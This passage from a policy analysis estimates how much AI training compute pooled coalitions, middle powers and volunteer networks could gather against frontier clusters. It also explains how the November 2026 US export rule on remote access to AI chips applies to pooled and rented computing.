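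Pooling would matter more for the next step, a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP or more. Zhangbei and Horinger together could perform almost exactly 2 × 10^27 FLOP in nine months, but only if splitting the run between them wasted no computing power. With a loss of 10% to 50%, they would reach between 1.0 and 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. Two or three more sites of similar size would make up the shortfall. However, the two sites' owners compete with each other, and combining Ascend chips with other accelerators is untested, which would be a further risk.

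Smaller Chinese companies and universities are in the same position as the twenty institutions. By pooling their computing power, they could do much more than each can alone, but they would need a large partner to approach the frontier.

### Europe and other middle powers

Middle powers have only a small share of the world's AI computing power to pool. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and the mid-sized countries' blueprint give the same American and Chinese shares of computing performance, leaving about a tenth for everyone else. Epoch AI's later count of all AI chips since 2022 gives the United States 72% and China 10%, leaving 18%. If the world total is 20 million H100 equivalents, 18% would be 3.6 million.

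But those figures count chips by location, and American companies own many of the chips in other countries. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Everyone else, including Chinese companies, other American companies, universities and governments, held the remaining 29%, or about 5.8 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has around 5 million.

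New sites abroad are also often intended for American companies. Epoch AI expects a data centre at Sines in Portugal to grow from 32,000 H100 equivalents in April 2026 to 470,000 by September 2027, with Microsoft as its user. The United Arab Emirates has the largest plans. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes an agreement for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and for imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Emirati company G42 owns the first large site, but the listed user is OpenAI. Epoch AI expects this site to reach 250,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2 million by 2028. A government might reserve part of such a site for a joint project, but it would first have to negotiate with the company that expects to use it.

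Public supercomputers are easier for governments to commit, but they are much smaller. If each of the 24,000 GPUs in Germany's Jupiter matched an H100, five machines of that size could perform 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in nine months at 40% utilisation, more than twice Grok 4's training compute. Five governments could therefore reach the mid-2025 frontier with machines that Europe already knows how to build. They would have to close those machines to other research for most of a year, and the result would arrive well after mid-2025.

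### Volunteers and gaming cards

The usual precedent for a large volunteer network is Folding@home, which asks people to lend their computers for simulations of how proteins move. At its peak in 2020 it had about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors. Epoch AI gives its top speed as 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, more than the world's 500 largest supercomputers of the time combined. A network running at that speed for 100 days would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as training GPT-4 took.

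Folding@home's GPUs were numerous but slow. Kryś and colleagues calculate that they supplied 94% of the network's computing power, or about 8 trillion operations per second each, less than a hundredth of an H100's 16-bit peak. At its height, all of Folding@home was about as fast as 2,500 H100s at full speed, or 6,000 at 40% utilisation. This comparison somewhat understates what volunteers could contribute to AI today, because gaming cards have improved and protein simulations need more precise arithmetic than AI does. Even so, Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, was already running at over a third of Folding@home's peak speed.

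Kryś and colleagues warn against converting Folding@home's speed directly into AI training capacity. Folding@home gives each computer a piece of a simulation that it can finish alone, whereas computers training a model together have to keep exchanging updates. Epoch AI calculates that, without compression, a computer on a typical home connection could synchronise a model of at most about 600 million parameters in ten minutes.

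Having many participants is itself a problem, because large networks lose much of their compute. Epoch AI's naive extrapolation suggests that a network of 10,000 sites would lose five-sixths. At that rate, Folding@home's 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be equivalent to only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of ordinary training, which is still seven times what Covenant-72B used but well short of what GPT-4 used. A network of hundreds of thousands of cards would presumably lose more. Such a network would also need to sustain its peak for months, but volunteers can switch off their computers at any time.

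It is unclear how many gaming cards people could lend today. Kryś and colleagues left a precise estimate, covering both consumer cards and small data centres, for future work.

### The largest clusters of 2026

While possible coalitions would have had tens of thousands of chips, the leading companies moved to hundreds of thousands and then to more than a million on one site. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has 1,475,000 H100 equivalents. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has 1,019,000, and three others have between 769,000 and 818,000 each. Together these five sites have about 4.9 million, more than the top of ChinaTalk's range for all the computing power Chinese companies could use, at home and abroad, some months earlier.

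The table compares 90 days of work at 40% utilisation.

| Pool | H100 equivalents | FLOP before distribution loss | FLOP after a 10% to 50% loss | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty research institutions | 20,000 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 3.1 to 5.5 × 10^25 | 6% to 11% |
| Five machines the size of Jupiter | 120,000 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 1.8 to 3.3 × 10^26 | 37% to 66% |
| A tenth of the chips inside China | 180,000 | 5.5 × 10^26 | 2.8 to 5.0 × 10^26 | 55% to 100% |
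| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 4.5 × 10^27 | One site, so no loss | About 9 times |

The last row is an upper limit because, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes, a company does not necessarily devote a whole data centre to one training run, and Colossus 2 has several users. Epoch AI also expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth only about 80% of the time. Neither caveat changes the comparison much. If SpaceXAI used a tenth of the site to train one model, it would still be using more than seven times as many chips as the twenty institutions, all at one site.

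The computing power a coalition would have to match is also growing. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028. In late 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, doubling every nine months. If both trends continue, the largest sites will hold a growing share of the world's chips, and a coalition will have to recruit a growing share of the rest to keep pace.

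### Epoch AI's forecast for open networks

The computing power of open networks of volunteers and small firms has grown faster than that of the frontier, though from almost nothing. In a December 2025 article, Epoch AI concluded that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably technically feasible, but that these networks are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

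The technical half depends on how much further the existing methods could reduce the data sent. If INTELLECT-1's developers had sent a quarter of the values at 4 bits, instead of all of them at 8, the same links could have served a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so a model eight times as large takes about 64 times the compute. Epoch AI thinks exchanging data during training could allow another doubling in size, and so another quadrupling of compute.

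Multiplied together, these savings would take INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25, slightly less than GPT-4. By the same rough reasoning, matching Grok 4's scale would take a model nearly six times larger again. Covenant-72B's stronger compression provides most of that increase, and faster links could provide the rest. Epoch AI says that developers have not tested many of these techniques at scale or in combination and that some will fail, so its optimism depends on there being enough alternatives.

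Whether the networks can find the chips is a separate matter. Since 2020 the largest decentralised runs have grown 600,000-fold in compute, which Epoch AI translates into about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20/5 = 4 each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in

ln(1,000) / ln(4) ≈ 5 years

The frontier would be 250 times ahead after one year, about 60 times after two, and about four times after four. Epoch AI estimates that catching up would take five and a half years, which implies a starting gap of nearly 2,000-fold. If the trend held from December 2025, the networks would catch up between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2031. The result also depends on the growth rate. A 600,000-fold increase over five years averages about 14-fold a year, and at that rate the networks would need more than six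 years to close the gap.

Epoch AI doubts that the trend will last because the same rate of growth requires far more hardware as networks get larger. A network with a handful of servers can grow 20-fold by adding a few dozen more, but one with thousands would need to recruit a large part of an industry. Epoch AI uses Folding@home and Bitcoin to estimate how large such networks might get. Folding@home's peak computing power would support a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Bitcoin's network represents some $30 billion of equipment and buildings, and the same money would pay for an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

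Bitcoin mining machines can't train language models, so the Bitcoin figure measures how much people have invested in a decentralised network that pays them, not how many usable chips exist. An AI network would have to raise that money again and compete with companies to buy accelerators.

From these two cases Epoch AI infers that today's networks could expand between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. With longer training times, that would allow runs with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute, which Epoch AI says could sustain the current growth for three to six years. But at the current 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase less than three years. Growth would have to slow to about fourfold a year to last three to six years, and that is slower than growth at the frontier. Epoch AI's own estimates therefore imply that the networks would run out of room to grow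 before they caught up.

They could assemble more computing power if they gained access to idle accelerators in data centres. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100 equivalents worldwide in late 2025, of which the largest data centre held less than 2%, and thought that a significant fraction of the total could be idle for long periods. Its *AI scaling* page adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. But most of the rest was held by companies with their own uses for it, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for running models was growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI also expects the leading laboratories to take a larger share within a few years, so spare capacity may become harder to find as the networks need more of it.

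Even a network with as much compute as a frontier developer would probably train a weaker model, because distributed training is less efficient. Epoch AI nevertheless expects decentralised runs not to trail very far behind, since better methods and hardware keep lowering the compute needed for any given capability. Small networks benefit too, so they can keep producing larger open models even if they never match the biggest runs.

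## Do US rules cover pooled and rented computing?

US export rules do not ban pooling computing power. Since 19 November 2026, however, suppliers have needed a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre abroad that gives restricted companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. BIS reads the rule as covering help with training a model for such a company, so joint training with one can fall under it. A coalition without restricted members or customers mainly has to consider the licences needed to buy its chips, which depend on where its members are.

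### Why renting chips was not exporting them

BIS controls exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A customer who rents accelerators over a network receives results but no chips. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, quotes the agency's reason, that the provider is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS also held that a foreigner could use a program on an American server without an export taking place, as long as they couldn't download it.

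The October 2023 control on sales to restricted companies applies to chips exported "for an entity" of that kind, but BIS did not say whether chips that a Malaysian data centre bought to serve a Chinese tenant were "for" the tenant. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but as a result of this gap they apparently could rent time on them in other countries.

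BIS issued warnings about such rentals in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS told suppliers to treat it as a red flag if a cloud provider trained AI models for Chinese companies, because the models might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained a model with such possible uses could end up on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named on it. These warnings concerned the model's purpose and didn't prohibit ordinary commercial rentals, however large.

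### The Diffusion Rule's limits on accumulation

The thresholds for single chips don't limit how many chips an organisation may collect. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 as its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have limited this in much of the world. The United States and 18 allies could receive unlimited quantities, while arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of refusal. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). At the H100's TPP of about 15,800, that is

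790,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s

A country that gave the United States satisfactory security commitments could have up to twice as much. BIS also made an exception for small orders. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) puts the limit for these orders at 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s.

Companies could apply for their own authorisation to build data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in guidance that a company with national authorisation would have an allocation separate from the country's. The country limits were therefore less strict than they looked, but they could still have mattered. The campus in Johor, which Epoch AI puts at 280,000 H100 equivalents, has more than five times Malaysia's default allocation, so its owners would have needed such authorisation.

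Even if BIS had enforced these limits, they would have restricted pooling only indirectly. BIS would have counted the chips going to each country or recipient, regardless of their use. Ten countries with default allocations could together have held 500,000 H100s and used them to train one model. A European coalition would have faced no quantity limit if all its members were in the allied group. The Diffusion Rule was better suited to stopping one country from building a very large stock than to stopping several owners from training a model together.

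BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and its November 2026 rule formally repeals most of it. A smaller volume limit applies to the H200s that the United States has agreed to sell to China. Under the January 2026 policy in the Federal Register (2026), total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers for use in the United States. That limit grows with American demand, unlike the Diffusion Rule's fixed totals.

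### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the current rule on 15 November 2026 and put it into force four days later. The full text is in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it is already binding, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence, following an executive order.

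The central provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer controlled AI chips, or servers containing them, if three conditions apply:

- the chips are going to a data centre outside the United States;
- the data centre provides, or will provide, restricted companies with access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, directly or indirectly;
- the person sending or transferring the chips has "knowledge" of this, which in export law includes being aware that it is highly probable.

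Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the 24 arms-embargoed countries whose companies count as restricted, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

BIS can still approve rentals that need a licence, and it reviews those applications case by case. If a Chinese company wants to buy the same chips for a data centre in a third country, BIS starts from a presumption of refusal. Renting is therefore still easier to get approved than buying, at least on paper.

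### What counts towards 12 million

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the covered chips in a group. The law firm behind the National Law Review article calculates that 758 H100s exceed the limit of 12 million, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a recipient import each year as a small order, and WilmerHale calls it notably low. However, the Diffusion Rule's limit applied to chips delivered to a recipient, while the new limit applies to the capacity that restricted companies can use.

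The limit also looks low compared with what frontier training needs. If 758 H100s ran for nine months, each doing as much useful work per hour as Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply, they would perform about 1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is half the estimated total for GPT-4 and 2% of that for Grok 4. The table shows the size of some training runs and coalitions from earlier sections, assuming all their computing power served restricted companies. The Covenant-72B figure assumes twenty participants with eight B200s each.

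| Pool | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 at its largest | 112 H100s | 1.8 million | 15% |
| Covenant-72B | 160 B200s | 5.8 million | 48% |
| One of the twenty research institutions | 1,000 H100s | 15.8 million | 1.3 times |
| All twenty institutions | 20,000 H100s | 317 million | 26 times |
| A run of Grok 4's size in nine months, at the same rate of work per chip | 37,000 H100s | 586 million | 49 times |

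The threshold applies to computing capacity, however long the chips are used. A restricted company that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds it, while one with access to 700 for three years does not. Efficiency lost by distributing the work doesn't affect the total either, because TPP is a chip's peak speed. A coalition that wastes half its compute because its copies of the model drift apart has the same aggregate TPP as an efficient one with the same chips.

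In the part of the rule closest to pooling, BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers" as well as within one site. The definition, which Legal 500 quotes, covers sites whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". A digital connection is enough, so the sites don't need a dedicated cable between them.

Low-communication training seems to fit the definition. In DiLoCo, every site holds a copy of the same model and the sites regularly combine their changes, so they both share work and replicate data. But the wording also fits an ordinary cloud company that moves its customers' jobs between buildings, which may be what BIS mainly had in mind. The quoted definition doesn't require common ownership, but it is unclear whether independent organisations that connect their computers for one training run count as "linked" during that run.

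Whether BIS counts sites together matters less for large coalitions than for networks of small sites. If twenty members supplied the 37,000 H100s in the last row of the table, each would have about 1,850, or 29 million TPP, and would exceed the threshold by itself if its capacity served a restricted company. With eight H100s per site, as in INTELLECT-1, no site would come near the threshold alone, so the rule could apply only if BIS counted the sites together.

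Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear whether a data centre must add together the access it gives to different restricted companies. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at the same site, their combined capacity exceeds 12 million TPP but neither company's share does. Given the rule's purpose, BIS has good reason to combine them if they are training one model together, and less reason if they have nothing to do with each other. The law firm advises data centres to document how they count.

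### What suppliers and data centres have to find out

A chip seller can't easily know who will rent a foreign data centre's computers, so BIS requires the seller to find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

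The inquiry also covers what customers do with the computing power. BIS's preamble to the rule includes data centres that rent to an unrestricted customer who trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data centres may have to change their contracts to get this information.

The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips lawfully and later starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence. Whoever possesses the chips is responsible, even if they had no part in the original sale. For example, a European laboratory might buy 2,000 H100s for its own research without a licence, but it would need one to use them later to train a model for a Chinese company, even though the chips had not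 moved. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn customers about this requirement.

The chips remain controlled when they are put into foreign equipment. Normally, American export law can exempt a foreign product with only a small proportion of American parts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies can't rely on that exemption if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

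Data centres that were already providing restricted companies with a "significant" volume of computing power before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Applying by then isn't enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. BIS doesn't define "significant" here, but WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million threshold. Data centres that miss the deadline may face future export restrictions.

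BIS exempts computing power that restricted companies use only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social network. It considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The supplier has to report the arrangement. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, software or other new content, so it doesn't help a coalition that wants to train a language model. Katten sees a possible contradiction with the preamble, where BIS writes that data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

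### The licence requirement for five countries

Chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now need a licence no matter who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptably high, and the Secretary of Commerce may add others to the list. BIS reviews applications case by case and takes into account how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials.

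A recipient doesn't need this licence if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Its supplier must instead send BIS monthly reports that identify the chips, their TPP, the quantity and the parties. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American-owned data centre in Malaysia is still subject to the restriction on serving Chinese companies.

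For a coalition of middle powers, this provision may matter more than the remote-access control. If a Brazilian university and a German one wanted the same accelerators for the same project, with no Chinese partner, only the Brazilian university's chips would need a licence under it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among the countries where chips need a licence, with an exception for certain preapproved organisations. BIS's summary lists only the other five countries. Earlier rules already required licences for most of the Middle East, which may explain the difference.

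### How the rule applies to the four kinds of coalition

*Companies inside China* already needed licences to import controlled American chips, and still do. The H200 policy also requires buyers in China to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, so a Chinese company can't assume its licence lets it share them. The legal position is less clear for American chips already in China. The new control applies to data centres "wherever located", which doesn't exclude Chinese ones, but BIS presents it as a measure against the use of data centres in third countries.

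American law may also cover Chinese-made accelerators. In May 2025 BIS warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, "risks violating" its regulations, presumably because American technology may have gone into making them. A coalition that combined Ascend chips with Nvidia's could therefore face legal questions about both. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have chips they design made abroad, because it gives foreign factories fewer ways to treat those chips as uncontrolled.

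*Restricted companies with partners or data centres abroad* are the main target. The rule covers a Chinese company that rents more than 758 H100s in a third country, as well as that company's foreign subsidiaries. The preamble's explanation applies if a foreign firm rents the chips and uses them to train a model for the Chinese company. The phrase "participating in the training" suggests that BIS also wanted to include firms that do only part of the work, as each member of a coalition would.

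Joint training with a partner that has its own data centre is harder to classify. BIS's examples involve a data centre with a customer, whereas this partner would be using its own machines. The classification then depends on whether the partner is providing computing power "for" the restricted company. BIS would have a strong argument that it is if the Chinese company ordered and paid for the model. If both partners contributed chips and both received the model, BIS could still argue that the partner's chips were being used partly for the Chinese company, but it isn't clear how much of their capacity should count towards the threshold.

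According to the National Law Review article, the rule doesn't cover computing power inside the United States, because chips in an American data centre have not been exported. This is odd for a policy meant to limit what Chinese companies can train. Cloud providers with American data centres still have some obligations, because the May 2025 warnings about weapons and military intelligence applied to providers wherever they were.

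Organisations that are short of chips can pool them without a licence under the new data-centre control if they are in unrestricted countries and don't train models for restricted companies or provide models to them. Katten expects data centres in Europe, for example, to be able to keep buying and running American hardware for ordinary customers. Unless they are American-owned, pool members in the five listed countries need licences for their chips. All members may have to answer more questions about their ownership and users.

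The phrase "providing SI models to a D:5 company" could cause difficulties for such a coalition when it finishes its model (D:5 is the legal name for the group of arms-embargoed countries). A contract to supply the model to a Chinese company seems to fit this description. It is much less clear whether publishing the weights for anyone to download, including Chinese companies, would count. The Diffusion Rule dealt with models directly, but controlled only the weights of certain closed ones. The November rule repeals that control, so BIS now regulates the chips used to train a model more closely than the model itself.

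*Open networks of volunteers and small firms* are the hardest to fit into the rule, which is written for data centres whose operators know their customers. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B were below the threshold even on the least favourable assumptions. A much larger network would exceed the threshold if BIS treated the participants' machines as linked data centres and a restricted company as the beneficiary. Both are doubtful when anyone may join and the network publishes the model, and a home computer with one gaming card is not a data centre in the usual sense.

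The rule lets BIS deal with unforeseen cases by telling individual companies that they need a licence to send specified items to particular people or places. This could settle whether a known organiser or supplier needs a licence, but it would be less useful against a network with no coordinator.

### The dispute over authority

The oldest objection to a rule of this kind is that BIS has the authority to regulate goods but not computing services. That authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale argues that BIS now appears to be regulating a service that foreign companies provide outside the United States, and doubts whether the Act supports every part of the rule.

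BIS has drafted the rule as a control on goods. The licence applies to the chips, and a change in their use counts as a transfer. This approach has precedents, since BIS has long required licences for some goods because of what the buyer plans to do with them. Stopping a supplier from shipping chips to a data centre that it knows will serve Chinese companies is a fairly small step from there. A new rental contract is harder to describe as a transfer when the operator bought the chips years ago and keeps them in the same racks. The legal risk is therefore greatest for the part of the rule that applies to chips after their sale, which would also cover an organisation that joined a coalition later.

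BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict access to AI chips through cloud services. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. That is reasonable, although an agency may also ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has. The bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law by 18 November 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

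In the new rule's preamble, BIS also claims that the October 2023 control always covered more than chips delivered to restricted companies. By its reading, chips were already "for" a restricted company if that company bought them indirectly or was the exclusive or main remote user (more than 50%) of the data centre's capacity. BIS urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

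This test is separate from the 12 million threshold because it depends on the company's share of the data centre. A Chinese company that uses 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s is the main user, although those chips have an aggregate TPP of only 9.5 million. A company that uses 1,000 of 100,000 H100s exceeds 12 million but is far from being the main user. If BIS's reading is correct, the test could affect a large share of the foreign capacity that Chinese companies rented before November 2026, since some data centres had a single dominant tenant.

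The wording gives BIS some support, because "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity", but the agency's own conduct weakens its case. In 2023 BIS asked the public how it should deal with cloud services, which would have been strange if it had just restricted the largest rentals. It had also told companies for years that computing services were outside its regulations, and it never publicly stated the 50% test in the 2023 rule. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review article describes them as retroactive.

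US agencies may disagree about the rule. BIS states in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. The main terms had not changed by 3 December, when Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) described them, but BIS could still revise the threshold or how it adds up capacity once the comment period ends.

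### Proposals to redraw the controls

Kryś and colleagues propose controlling networking equipment and memory bandwidth more closely. This would make the controls depend less on arithmetic speed, which the new rule still uses as its only measure of computing power. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that BIS left the technical thresholds for individual chips unchanged.

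Controls on networking equipment would probably do little to restrict the links between distant sites. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and equipment for such speeds is too common to withhold. The controls could have more effect inside each site, where chips still need very fast connections to split a large model between them. A coalition with a few large sites depends on these internal networks as much as a single developer does. However, Huawei is a major manufacturer of network equipment, so China would depend less on American suppliers for this equipment than for accelerators.

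The argument for measuring memory bandwidth is stronger. Generating text, including in reinforcement learning, depends heavily on memory speed, so aggregate TPP understates what a pool of chips like the H20 can contribute. BIS already limits memory bandwidth in its H200 policy and controls some high-bandwidth memory, so it could add a limit on total bandwidth to the data-centre rule without a new kind of measurement. It would be difficult to set that limit without also covering a lot of ordinary commercial work.

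Chatham House suggests thresholds for training compute, which would address a different weakness. The November rule counts the capacity available to restricted companies at a given time, while a compute threshold would count the total operations used to train a model, however many months or sites that took. It could apply to a coalition regardless of who owned the chips or whether they were American. But BIS can require a licence when someone ships a chip, and a training run involves no shipment to license. Governments would have to rely on developers and data centres to report their runs, and if a coalition spanned several countries, they would first have to agree on which member should report.

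## What have restricted companies done, and can enforcement keep up?

Chinese companies have coped with the controls mainly by finding more chips for themselves. They have sought licences to buy American chips, rented computing power in other countries and begun to train on Chinese-made chips. American prosecutors also allege that smugglers have supplied chips to buyers in China. None of this requires a company to share a training run, but each route affects how many chips a coalition could gather.

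### Licensed purchases

BIS approved far more AI chip sales to China in early 2026 than the sellers seem to have delivered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that sellers asked to export 3.4 million chips and BIS approved more than 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

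Both chips do arithmetic at least as fast as an H100, so full delivery would have increased the computing power inside China by about half. Several buyers would have had enough chips to train a model of Grok 4's size on their own. The table uses approvals reported by Outlook India and Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. It treats each chip as one H100 and divides Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 246 million H100-hours, by the number of chips to estimate training time.

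| Buyer | Chips approved | Time to train a model of Grok 4's size alone |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | About 150,000 | Just over 2 months |
| Tencent | 150,000 | Just over 2 months |
| Didi | About 100,000 | 3 to 4 months |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 4 to 5 months |
| Baidu | 43,000 | About 8 months |
| BYD | 4,000 | About 7 years |

Only BYD, a carmaker, would have needed a partner to finish within nine months. The others would have had to set aside all their new chips for one model, but most would have needed them for only part of the nine months.

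However, an approval only permits a sale. Mathur notes that the committee's records mark the orders for Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Didi as "not shipped". Outlook India reports that by May about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200 but had received none. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The number delivered is unknown, but these accounts suggest it was a small fraction of the number approved.

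Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on export controls, criticised the approvals, saying that more than 30% of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on that list, and together they account for 272,000 of the chips, or 31%. The Commerce Department replied that its January 2026 policy added significant security requirements. The committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to use intermediaries that may have been fronts for smuggling.

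Nvidia still sells weaker chips in China, which brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. So Chinese companies are still lawfully adding to their stock of chips, but these are less useful for training than the H200s would have been.

### Renting in Southeast Asia

Renting has probably given Chinese companies more computing power than any other route. After the United States stopped them in 2023 from ordering chips through foreign affiliates, many turned to data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, according to AFP's *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. By ChinaTalk's median estimate, chips abroad supply more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies.

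American policy made it easier for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* explains that in May 2025, days before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, the US government announced that it would not enforce the rule. The government didn't replace it until November 2026. For those eighteen months, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence, and Chinese companies could rent them.

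Unlike a member of a pool, a developer with enough money to rent many accelerators in one building, with fast links between them, avoids the delays and losses of training across distant sites. It also doesn't have to share its methods or its finished model. As long as large rentals were available, a Chinese developer had little technical reason to join a coalition.

The November 2026 rule is meant to close this route above a set amount of computing power. The Commerce Department said in a statement that it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (quoted in CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*).

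People in the Chinese industry expect the rule to hurt. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the rule and American efforts to prevent distillation (training a model to imitate the output of a stronger one) amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Zhang Yi, who founded the research firm iiMedia, expects acute short-term pressure on training large models and building data centres.

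The rule has had much less effect on companies that mainly use AI models in their products. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology firm, said few of them train models, and those that do can manage without the most powerful chips. This fits the rule's aim of restricting large-scale training.

These predictions date from the first weeks after the rule appeared, and nobody has yet measured its effect. Data centres that already served Chinese companies still have time to obtain licences, and BIS may grant some.

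### The Super Micro charges

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with helping to smuggle American AI technology worth at least $2.5 billion to China, according to Reuters reporters Singh, Freifeld and Nellis. One is a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds AI servers, and the other two also had links to it. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it cooperated with investigators. Prosecutors have yet to prove the charges in court.

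According to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026), prosecutors say the three sold the servers to a company in Southeast Asia and arranged for them to reach customers in China. The trade publication Converge Digest reads the indictment as describing about $2.5 billion in server purchases during 2024 and 2025, and as specifically alleging that $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. On that reading, the $2.5 billion covers all the purchases, and the amount that reached China may be smaller.

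Epoch AI's cost estimate for a hypothetical 10-gigawatt network implies a price of about $40,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 60,000 accelerators and $510 million roughly 13,000. A single developer with 60,000 H100s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in less than six months.

But Bloomberg describes several Chinese customers, and it isn't clear from public accounts how the servers were divided among them. If the chips ended up with many buyers, each might have too few to train a frontier model. Pooling would then be more useful to them than to a company that can rent a whole cluster. It would also be riskier, because each buyer would have to tell its partners what hardware it had.

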